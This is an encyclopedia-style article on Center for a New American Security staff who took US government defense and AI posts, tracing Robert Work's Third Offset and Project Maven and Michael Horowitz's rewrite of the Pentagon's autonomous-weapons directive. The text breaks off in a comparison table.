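# Center for a New American Security staff in US government AI and defense posts

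## CNAS and the people who moved between it and government

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that studies defense and foreign policy and tries to persuade officials to act on its recommendations. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both been Defense Department officials in Bill Clinton's administration, founded it in early 2007. Its staff, fellows and board members have since held senior posts in the Department of Defense (which the second Trump administration calls the Department of War), the State Department and the White House. Some of those posts included power over how the US military develops, buys and uses artificial intelligence.

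CNAS's founders wanted to "reclaim the pragmatic center" of the national security debate, according to its leaflet *About the Center for a New American Security* (2012). In the same leaflet, CNAS says it measures its success by "how effectively our ideas and our people influence U.S. policy." Placing people in government is therefore one of its stated purposes, and CNAS still describes preparing national security leaders as a key part of its mission.

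Critics saw a partisan project from the start. Roll Call's *Clinton White House Vets Dominate New Think Tank* (2007) found that 16 of 23 founders, directors and advisers had ties to Bill or Hillary Clinton. Hillary Clinton, then the front-runner for the Democratic nomination, gave the keynote at CNAS's launch that June. Campbell denied any "Clintonista" slant and said more Republicans were on their way. One Republican, Richard Armitage, a deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, had already joined. But when the reporter asked whether the Democratic Party still had a hawkish wing, Campbell answered, "We are it." CNAS has always had Republicans on its boards, but it leaned Democratic.

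Clinton lost the nomination, but Barack Obama still hired from CNAS. Dreazen called it a "top farm team" for the incoming administration in *Obama Dips Into Think Tank For Talent* (2008), and by January 2010 RealClearWorld's *The Cult of Counter-Insurgency* (2010) counted 14 former CNAS people in Obama's Pentagon and State Department. Lozada noted in *The 'It' Think Tank* (2009) that the American Enterprise Institute had wielded similar influence under Bush and had helped develop the 2007 troop surge in Iraq.

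### How an administration fills its posts

An American president makes about 4,000 political appointments, roughly 1,300 of which need the Senate's consent. In many other countries, permanent civil servants run the ministries under a handful of politicians. For a senior Pentagon job, the president chooses a candidate and the FBI checks the candidate's background. The candidate files a public financial disclosure and signs an agreement to sell certain holdings or stay out of certain decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee then holds a hearing, and the full Senate votes. Obama announced Flournoy's nomination on January 8, 2009, and the Senate confirmed her on February 9, a far shorter wait than many nominees have.

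Many influential jobs don't require Senate confirmation, including most National Security Council staff positions and the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretaries. An administration can also put people to work while their nominations are pending. The day after Joe Biden's inauguration, CNAS (2021) announced that Ely Ratner, its director of studies, would be a special assistant to the Secretary of Defense. It also announced that Susanna Blume, who ran its defense program, would join the Pentagon's office for cost assessment as a senior adviser "performing the duties of" the director. Ratner became an assistant secretary that July, after the Senate confirmed him.

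Think tanks are a good source of political appointees. A president-elect has about eleven weeks to find hundreds of people who know a subject, share the new administration's outlook and can leave their jobs at once. Think-tank fellows have usually served in government before, and their publications show what they think. According to the Washington Times (2025), officials who leave with one administration usually take think-tank jobs on the subjects they handled in office, and many return to government years later when power changes hands again.

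Ethics rules do little to slow movement between think tanks and government. Federal law forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial stake, and it bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year after they leave. They can still join a think tank's staff or board the next day. For people entering government, a non-profit salary creates fewer conflicts of interest than shares in an arms manufacturer.

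### The main movers

These officials' ties to CNAS vary widely in strength. An employee works there full time and writes under its name. An adjunct fellow has a main job elsewhere, often at a university, and contributes occasionally. A board member oversees the organization and may not write for it. The last column below shows whether the official could write, sign or fund AI policy.

| Person | CNAS tie | Government post | Authority over AI |
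|---|---|---|---|
| Michèle Flournoy | Co-founder; president 2007–09; chief executive 2014–17; board chair since 2021 | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, 2009–12 | Little; she left before the first directive on autonomous weapons |
| Kurt Campbell | Co-founder; board member until 2021 and since May 2025 | Assistant secretary of state, 2009–13; White House Indo-Pacific coordinator, 2021–24; deputy secretary of state, 2024–25 | Indirect, through China policy |
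| Robert Work | Chief executive 2013–14 | Under Secretary of the Navy, 2009–13; Deputy Secretary of Defense, 2014–17 | Yes |
| Colin Kahl | Senior fellow until 2014 | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, 2021–23 | Yes |
| Ely Ratner | Director of studies until 2021 | Assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific, 2021–25 | Indirect, through China policy |
| Michael Horowitz | Adjunct senior fellow before 2022 | Head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, 2022–24; deputy assistant secretary, 2024–25 | Yes |
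| Susanna Blume | Defense program director until 2021 | Led the Pentagon's cost assessment office from 2021 | Indirect, through budgets |
| Avril Haines | Board member until 2021 | Director of National Intelligence, 2021–25 | Partial; AI in the intelligence agencies |
| Doug Beck | Board member before 2023 and since October 2025 | Head of the Defense Innovation Unit, 2023–25 | Yes |
| Nate Fick | Chief executive 2009–12; returned February 2026 | Ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, 2022–25 | Partial; AI diplomacy |
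| James Mattis | Board member before 2017 | Secretary of Defense, 2017–18 | Yes |
| Elbridge Colby | Senior fellow until 2017; defense program director 2018–19 | Deputy assistant secretary of defense, 2017–18; Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from April 2025 | Yes, in the second post |
| David Feith | Adjunct senior fellow after 2021 | White House senior director for technology and national security, early 2025 | Yes, for about ten weeks |

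Colby, Mattis and Feith all served under Donald Trump, so people with CNAS ties also join Republican administrations, though in smaller numbers and with weaker ties. ProPublica's *Center for a New American Security*, a database entry that runs to October 2019, lists four people with CNAS connections in the first Trump administration. It records only Colby as an employee. Mattis had sat on the board, Ellen Lord (later the Pentagon's chief buyer) had been an adviser, and Michael Flynn had been a paid consultant.

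Alexander Velez-Green is a borderline case. He did research at CNAS in the mid-2010s and joined the Pentagon's policy office in 2025. In between, he worked for a Republican senator and for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and those jobs explain the appointment much better than his time at CNAS does.

### Flournoy's circuit

Michèle Flournoy's career is an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the outside bodies that study, advise or sell to it. She ran CNAS twice and held a government post in between; *Michèle Flournoy Named Chair of CNAS Board of Directors* (Stevens, 2021) gives the dates. She still chaired the board in May 2026, when CNAS (2026) announced a new director.

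As Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, she oversaw military plans and was, according to an Aspen Institute biography, the Secretary's "principal advisor" on national security and defense policy. The same office drafts the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. During her tenure, the work was mostly on Afghanistan, and later Libya. The first version of the directive came out in November 2012, nine months after she left.

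She argued for military AI later, from outside government. In a 2020 interview with the trade publication Defense News, she favored moving money from traditional forces into unmanned systems. That November, in a CNAS report, *Sharpening the U.S. Military Edge*, she urged the next administration to prioritize AI, cyber warfare and autonomous systems to keep the military's technological edge over China.

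In *Building Trust through Testing* (2020), written with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, she also argued that the Pentagon was not ready to test the machine-learning systems it was about to buy. The Pentagon built its test procedures around hardware and conventional software, which engineers can check against a fixed specification. A machine-learning system may fail on data unlike its training data, and its behavior can change each time developers retrain it, so one round of tests before delivery proves rather little. The report called for testing throughout a system's life, and for the money, facilities and trained staff to do it.

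The objections to Flournoy begin with WestExec Advisors, which published that report. She co-founded the consultancy in 2017 with Antony Blinken, later Biden's secretary of state. It advised companies, including technology firms, on dealing with government and did not publish a client list. Flournoy also sat on the board of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which paid her about $440,000 over two years, mostly in stock options, and she advised Pine Island Capital, a private equity firm that was raising money to invest in military technology. When she became a leading candidate for Secretary of Defense in late 2020, critics on the left and at watchdog groups argued that the public could not judge her advice without knowing who paid her. The Project on Government Oversight also attacked her suggestion that Congress consider a new type of funding authority for developing and testing digital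 technology. It called her language "opaque" and saw the idea as a way around oversight.

WestExec replied that it had confidentiality agreements with clients and that it did not lobby. This did not address the critics' complaint, because readers of the testing report still could not tell whether any company with a stake in the Pentagon's test budget was also a WestExec client. It was a fair answer to a charge of lawbreaking, but few critics were making that charge. However, CNAS had published on robotic warfare in 2014, three years before WestExec existed, so the argument cannot have come from the firm's clients. Stricter testing would also be an odd request to make on behalf of companies that want to sell quickly, although the report also recommended a faster process.

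Nominees have to name every client that paid them more than $5,000 in a year. When Biden nominated Blinken and Haines, who, like Flournoy, had worked at WestExec, their filings made a good part of the firm's client list public. Blinken listed Boeing and Facebook. Flournoy never had to file because Biden chose Lloyd Austin, a retired general, for Secretary of Defense. Austin also had a tie to Pine Island Capital, so hers is unlikely to be the reason she didn't get the job.

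### The traffic since 2025

In May 2025, CNAS (2025) announced that two officials who had left government with the Biden administration were joining its board. Campbell was returning to the board, and Anne Neuberger had been a deputy national security adviser responsible for parts of the White House's AI policy. CNAS recruited Neuberger after she had held power over AI, so her seat on the board is not evidence of where her policies came from.

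Doug Beck left the CNAS board in 2023 to run the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, including AI, for the military. He resigned in August 2025 and was back on the board by October. Nate Fick began running CNAS in 2009, and CNAS announced his appointment in the same notice as Campbell's swearing-in at the State Department. Fick later became the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy and returned to CNAS in February 2026.

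While former officials were returning, the Pentagon was reducing serving officials' contact with think tanks. In June 2025 the head of the Air Force, General David Allvin, still appeared at CNAS's annual conference. In July the Pentagon pulled its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum a few days before it opened. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* reported that the Pentagon then suspended participation in all think-tank events. Former officials told The Washington Times that they had needed only a supervisor's or commander's approval to attend such events. Under a new vetting system, the Pentagon's public affairs office would examine each one. Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official and an adjunct fellow at CNAS, objected that the department was isolating itself from friends and from chances to explain its policies.

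The written rules are softer than the July freeze. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a September 15 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reserved the right to refuse any host that lacked "professionalism" but promised to engage with institutions that disagree with the department. In practice, officials still need permission, as Senator Mike Rounds said in November 2026 at a security conference in Halifax, Canada, which the administration had barred Pentagon officials from attending. Gillies (2026) reported in *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* that Rounds expected no real change from the past year or so.

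Hegseth next cancelled military fellowships at 22 institutions, naming CNAS among them. His memo, the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), signed on February 27, ended 93 Senior Service College fellowships from the 2026–27 academic year. These fellowships let officers pursue advanced study at universities, think tanks and federal agencies, often on their way to higher command, according to Fox 21's *Pentagon’s break with Ivy League leaves colleges bracing for further changes*. Harvard lost 21 places, and seven Washington non-profits lost 15 between them, including two at CNAS.

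The memo allowed fellows already in place to finish their year. It does not mention research contracts, think-tank events or political appointments, and it does not affect the military's tuition assistance or officer training programs. Hegseth made the cut sound much bigger in his video, where he announced the "complete and immediate cancellation" of all attendance at a string of universities. Blackman (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’*, noted that the memo ended only one kind of fellowship, and Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, also spoke of "selected" programs. The memo does not mention CNAS's own part-time fellowship for younger professionals either. The fellowship's 2026 class, which CNAS (2026) had announced a month earlier, included serving military and Defense Department staff.

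Two officers a year is a small loss for CNAS, but none of the 21 institutions on the memo's list of possible replacements is an independent think tank, and one criterion for inclusion is "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department." That criterion is hard to reconcile with the September promise to hear from people who disagree. Any harm to the military's work on AI would come mainly from weaker links with universities. Carrie Lee, a former professor in the military's senior education system, said in NOTUS's *Hegseth’s Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members* that the department was cutting itself off from a major engine of research just as it was "leaning into artificial intelligence." Ma (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that Carnegie Mellon, which lost five places, houses the Army's AI center.

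Former CNAS staff could still take political office. Colby, who once ran CNAS's defense program, was already the Pentagon's policy chief when Hegseth signed the memo.

### Four questions for each case

A CNAS position on an official's résumé is weak evidence that CNAS shaped what the official did. The answers to four questions can provide better evidence in any particular case.

- What had CNAS published before the official took the job? A report that came out afterwards may only be describing a policy already under way. The author matters too, because a board member like Beck need not have had anything to do with the think tank's reports.
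- What power did the official hold? A Deputy Secretary of Defense can start a program and find money for it. A deputy assistant secretary can draft a rule, but someone more senior has to sign it.
- What policy followed, and how closely does its text match what CNAS had proposed? "More AI" is too vague to count as a match.
- Who else wanted it? By the late 2010s military commanders, members of Congress, technology companies and rival think tanks were all pressing for faster adoption of AI and a harder line on China. If the policy would probably have happened under an official with no CNAS tie, then CNAS's share of the credit or blame is small, however neatly the dates line up.

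## Robert Work and the Pentagon's turn to AI

While running CNAS, Robert Work described how he thought the military should prepare for robots and AI, and within months he had the power to act on his ideas. He was a retired Marine colonel who had worked for much of the 2000s at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington defense think tank, and had then been Under Secretary of the Navy before leading CNAS for about a year. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, CNAS's director of studies, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, and in February Obama nominated him as Deputy Secretary of Defense.

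### The argument of *20YY*

Work and Brimley began with guided weapons, which correct their course in flight. Unguided shells and bombs become less accurate with range, so armies had to use huge numbers of them. A guided missile is about as accurate at its maximum range as close up. The US military tied these weapons into "battle networks" of sensors that find targets, command posts that assign them, and aircraft, ships or guns that fire at them. Guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the munitions American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For two decades the United States had a near-monopoly on fighting this way.

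By 2014 the American monopoly on guided weapons was ending. China had missiles that could reach American bases throughout East Asia and American aircraft carriers well out to sea. Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah, and even a small armed group could load a commercial drone with explosives.

The Pentagon could not afford to respond by buying more of the usual ships and aircraft. Pay and benefits for each active-duty service member had risen 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and stealthy crewed aircraft cost far more than the models they replaced. Work and Brimley therefore expected American forces to shrink just as enemy fire became more dangerous. Unmanned systems offered a solution because the Pentagon could buy large numbers of cheap machines and accept losses, as long as enough of the swarm survived to do the job.

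Remote control would not be enough for this, because an enemy can jam the link to an operator and some engagements are too fast for a human to control. The two authors thought people would keep an advantage in judgment for some time. Their model was chess, where teams of humans and computers were beating both grandmasters and computers playing alone. But they also expected that fewer decisions would need a human over time.

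They also expected commercial companies to build much of the technology. Government research had produced stealth and satellite navigation, but by 2014 companies selling to consumers and businesses were ahead in computing, AI and robotics. These companies would pay much of the development cost, but they would also sell to anyone, so the United States could expect less warning of what its rivals were building.

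The advice to the Pentagon was less detailed. Work and Brimley called for new concepts of how to fight, more research spending, and new kinds of units and weapons, and wanted the Pentagon to start immediately. They did not estimate the cost or name any program to start or cancel.

### The Third Offset Strategy

The Deputy Secretary is the Pentagon's second-ranking official and runs it day to day. Work led the internal bargaining over the budget, and he could order studies from any part of the department and create new teams by memo. Congress still had to provide the money, and the Secretary could overrule him.

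In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset strategy and put Work in charge of it. An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of organizing around it to cancel out an opponent's strengths. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it relied on guided weapons. The third offset was a response to Russia and China catching up. Work told a forum covered by USNI News (2016) that they had already reached parity in areas from sensor networks to logistics.

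He gave a detailed account at a CNAS forum in December 2015, which CNAS published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). He named five technical areas:

- **Learning systems** for jobs that are too big or too fast for people, such as spotting early signs of an attack, defending networks, or working out in mid-flight how to counter an unfamiliar radar signal.
- **Human-machine collaboration**, where a computer helps a person decide. His example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which gathers data from all around the aircraft into one display.
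- **Assisted human operations**, meaning wearable electronics and perhaps exoskeletons.
- **Human-machine combat teaming**, where crewed and unmanned vehicles fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopters and Gray Eagle drones already did.
- **Networked semi-autonomous weapons** that keep working under cyberattack or without GPS.

When Work repeated the list a few minutes later, he called the last item simply "autonomous weapons." The slip matters because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 treats the two differently. Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defense at machine speed and cited Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically selects which incoming rockets to ignore.

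Much of the speech follows *20YY* closely, although some of the report's worries had gone.

| Subject | *20YY*, January 2014 | Work's speech, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Rivals are catching up in guided weapons, with China the main example | The same, with Russia now alongside China and fresh evidence from the war in eastern Ukraine |
| Technology | Eleven fields, including AI, 3D printing and electric weapons | AI and autonomy above all |
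| People and machines | Chess teams as the model | Chess again, to explain human-machine collaboration |
| Commercial lead | Rivals can buy what American firms invent | The same, plus a new Pentagon unit and a venture fund to reach those firms |
| Human enhancement | Drugs and exoskeletons both under discussion | Assistance only; enhancement needs a separate decision |
| Risk of accidental war | Drones could make a crisis harder to control | No discussion |
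| Action | Research and new concepts, with no budget | War games, experiments and demonstrations, with money |

The idea of an offset aimed at deterring two great powers was also new. *20YY* uses the word "offset" to refer to the Cold War, and its discussion of deterrence is mostly about how robots might weaken it. In September 2013, Japan had scrambled fighters when a Chinese drone flew toward the disputed Senkaku islands. Work and Brimley feared more incidents like this once the machines on both sides could act on their own.

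### Vague, and short of money

Work told the CNAS audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget, not $30 billion. He was probably counting the five-year plan that accompanies each budget, because the February 2016 request set aside about $3.6 billion for 2017 and $18 billion over five years. Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation* dates the strategy's official start to that request. The first year's money was about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's total request, which is very little for a strategy that Work was comparing to the nuclear build-up of the 1950s.

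His defense was that both earlier offsets had also begun when budgets were low, and that cheap experiments would show the next administration where to put its money once spending rose. This was a reasonable way to run research, but it left the strategy's future to the next administration. The Trump administration dropped the name, but its 2018 National Defense Strategy, which Elbridge Colby helped write, kept the focus on China and Russia and the interest in AI.

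The criticism that the strategy was vague is harder to answer. At a friendly event in December 2016, two years after Hagel's announcement, the moderator still began by asking for a definition of the third offset, according to the Brookings (2016) transcript. The strategy's five areas ranged from wearable electronics to robot swarms, so almost any program manager could claim to be part of it. Work had presented the areas as hypotheses to test, which explains their breadth but doesn't help anyone decide what to cut.

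Brimley, who was moderating the CNAS forum, raised an objection he kept hearing, that enthusiasts for technology misunderstood the human nature of war and neglected training, personnel and overseas bases. Work replied that the whole purpose was to make people fight better. He pointed out that every major army had access to tanks, radios and aircraft between the world wars, and that Germany gained its advantage by combining them. He was less convincing about the network that all five areas would depend on. Many people in the department doubted that they could protect it from attack. Work answered that good design made this possible and that protecting the network was a requirement in any case.

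### Project Maven

Work stayed in office for the first six months of the Trump administration and started his longest-lasting program during that time. His April 26, 2017, memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Its first job was to find and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and to alert analysts to them. The team had to label data, obtain algorithms and computing power, and add the results to existing systems in 90-day sprints. The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence oversaw the team, but it reported directly to Work every month.

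The Pentagon chose drone video deliberately. Allen (2017), an analyst who later wrote for CNAS, explained that outside experts had advised it to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where mistakes would not cost lives, and drone video met these criteria. A team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of their work was counting cars and people by eye.

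Maven began with six people, none of them an expert in AI. They recruited companies and had people label more than 150,000 images by hand, because a neural network learns to recognize trucks from images already labeled as trucks. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, told the Department of Defense's news service that the immediate aim was to recognize 38 classes of object. Analysts tried early versions and reported problems while developers were still building the software. The first algorithms reached analysts on real missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the project was funded, at a cost of about $70 million. Pentagon programs usually take years to get that far. Allen called the result an incredible success based on the speed of delivery and praise from users, but he gave no error rates.

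He also worried that the work might lead to targeting, because software that counts cars can also help establish whether someone is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target. Employees at Google, one of Maven's contractors, had the same worry. In spring 2018 several thousand signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google answered that its tools only flagged images for people to review. In June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Work, who had left office by then, criticized the protesters for overlooking the lives that better analysis could save. Maven continued with other suppliers, chiefly the data company Palantir.

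### The task force and the national commission

Work returned to CNAS as a senior fellow after leaving the Pentagon in July 2017. He also joined the board of Raytheon, the missile manufacturer, which paid him while he advised the public on military technology. In 2018 CNAS set up a task force on AI and national security led by Work and Andrew Moore, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who soon went to run AI for Google's cloud business. *The American AI Century*, a 2019 CNAS blueprint with a foreword by Work, called for $25 billion a year in federal spending on AI research by 2025.

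Work had more influence as vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress wrote some of the commission's early recommendations into the defense authorization act for 2021. One had the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Another set up a task force to plan shared computing power for academic researchers, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the shared system in 2024.

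The commission's final report of March 2021 also urged subsidies for American chip factories, and Congress provided about $52 billion for the industry in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Chip companies and senators from both parties had been campaigning for that money since 2020, so the commission deserves only a little of the credit. The commission did not get the academy it proposed for government technologists, or the $32 billion a year it wanted for non-defense AI research by 2026.

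### Whose ideas were they?

CNAS was too generous when it claimed that *20YY* became the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset, in a tribute to Brimley, who died in January 2018. The report's notes cite older sources. In a 1993 paper for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, Michael Vickers described a world in which other countries had matched American guided weapons. The office ran a series of war games called "Future Warfare 20XX" between 1995 and 2000, and Work and Brimley adapted their title from it. Work had developed much of his thinking about guided weapons in 2006, during a year of discussions with Barry Watts at CSBA. CSBA also published its own proposal for a new offset strategy in October 2014, a month before Hagel's speech.

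Work's superiors wanted the strategy too. Hagel launched it, and his successor, Ash Carter, continued it and made links with technology companies one of his priorities. Pellerin (2015), writing for the Pentagon's news service, described teaming troops with machines as Carter and Work's best new idea. Work also cited a number of internal studies that all pointed toward AI and autonomy. These studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because the department's leaders had commissioned several of them and the people doing the work could easily guess what their bosses hoped to find.

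CNAS gave Work a year to write, a co-author and a friendly platform. Flournoy introduced him when he returned to CNAS in January 2015 to explain the strategy, in a session published as Work and Palomeros's *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (2015). In his December speech he quoted Colby, then a CNAS fellow, and advertised a paper that Brimley was publishing that day. But *20YY* is better evidence of what Work already believed than of CNAS changing his mind. Maven depended even less on CNAS. *20YY* discusses the analysis of huge data sets but doesn't propose anything like Maven, and Work's decision to have the project report straight to him did much to speed it up.

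### Maven, Replicator and a new command

Maven nearly stalled in the bureaucracy after Work left. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the Pentagon was dividing the project among different offices and that an official blamed Congress for delaying the move. Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, fared better. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract in 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The system now combines many streams of intelligence and speeds up the choice of targets.

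In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, who holds Work's old job, designated the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), he promised stable funding and gave the department until the end of September to complete the change. The system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

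Much of that growth came with the war against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure doesn't show how often the software or its users picked the wrong target. This use of Maven is also very different from the original project, which the Pentagon chose because errors would do little harm.

The swarms of cheap machines, the other half of *20YY*, took longer. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, Biden's Deputy Secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones and boats within two years. The Defense Innovation Unit, under Doug Beck, ran much of it. Replicator had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced it in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon then asked for roughly $54 billion for the group in 2027,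 according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a rival think tank. That request is about 15 times what the Third Offset was due to get in its first year.

The war in Ukraine explains the change better than anything CNAS published. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. It also doubts that Maven can direct that many drones, because Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting, and the Army, Navy and Air Force are each developing their own systems.

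*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026, and that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. It would put the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to set it up, plans to send Trump a choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Congress had not passed any when Vincent (2026) reported the plan in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Under the fallback in West's memo, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has.

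## Michael Horowitz and the rules on autonomous weapons

The rules on autonomous weapons began inside the Pentagon, unlike the ideas Robert Work brought there from a think tank. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger on the Pentagon's civilian staff, led the working group that drafted the first of them, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. After leaving government, he joined CNAS and began writing with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and adjunct fellow at CNAS. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

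### What Scharre and Horowitz argued

In 2014 diplomats in Geneva started discussing whether to restrict autonomous weapons, but they couldn't agree on what the term meant. Scharre and Horowitz took up the problem in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a CNAS working paper of February 2015. They thought people were using "autonomy" for three different things: how closely a human supervises a machine, how sophisticated the machine is, and which task it does by itself. A machine's sophistication doesn't determine how closely it is supervised, since a crude device can act without supervision and a very sophisticated one can require human approval.

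They argued that the task matters most for weapons. Their test was whether a person had decided that specific targets should be attacked. By that test, a homing missile that chases the aircraft a pilot chose is semi-autonomous, however well it steers itself, while a weapon that searches for targets nobody has identified is autonomous. Few such weapons existed, but at least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could fire by themselves at incoming missiles or shells while a human watched.

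A month later they turned to "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to put into international law. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) broke it into three parts. The operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and has training on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Horowitz and Scharre warned against demanding more control over autonomous weapons than soldiers have ever had over ordinary ones. Second World War bomber crews, for example, had very little control over where their bombs landed.

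That is a sensible warning, but the three parts mostly describe what a careful military would say it already does. They leave open how much an operator must know about each target, which was the campaigners' main concern.

Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 CNAS report, *AI and International Stability*, was about accidental war between rivals that don't trust each other enough to sign a disarmament treaty. They recommended confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps that make each side's behavior easier to predict. Their model was the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for dangerous encounters between their ships. They proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles, more openness about how militaries test AI, and areas where neither side would send autonomous systems. They also wanted nuclear powers to promise strict human control over launch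 decisions and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles.

### Horowitz's power in the Pentagon

In April 2022 Horowitz became the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, part of the policy organization that Colin Kahl then headed. He became deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities in July 2023 and returned to academia in 2024. He could draft rules and argue for them within the Pentagon, but the new directive needed Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's approval to take effect, which it did on January 25, 2023.

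The directive was going to be rewritten anyway. The 2012 text required the Pentagon to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would expire in November 2022.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The latest public version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" on its own once activated, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot.

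Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate." According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and where it is used. A commander who understands a weapon and decides in advance when and where to use it may satisfy the rule without seeing the target.

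Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they are exempt. Operator-supervised systems are exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval either. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

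Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a 20-kilometer square for an hour, looks for one model of mobile missile launcher and destroys any it finds without an operator's approval. No operator picks the individual launchers, and under the directive a particular model of tank or aircraft is not a "specific target group," so the drone is autonomous. Because it attacks with explosives, none of the exemptions applies.

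The Army must submit the drone for approval before formal development, the stage that follows early design work. The request goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must then all approve it. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also check that the drone will stay within the commander's limits on time and area and, if it can't, will break off or ask for instructions. The Army also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

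Once the Army has built and tested the drone, the drone must pass a second review before any unit can use it in operations. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. The reviewers now require results from realistic tests against an enemy who fights back, trained operators, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it acts in unintended ways. If the Army later retrains it to target artillery in a different country, and the change is substantial, the drone must pass both reviews again.

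The Army could avoid all this by having an operator confirm every launcher before the drone strikes. But the definitions don't clearly settle the case where the drone keeps the software for attacking alone and the Army merely promises not to use it, because one definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its makers intend. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although operators make the final decision.

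Its harder case is a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which an operator can lawfully select as a group. If the tanks have scattered twenty minutes later, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

### What changed in 2023

Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the language. The two texts mostly support his description.

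| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 15 pages | About 24 pages, with a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review |
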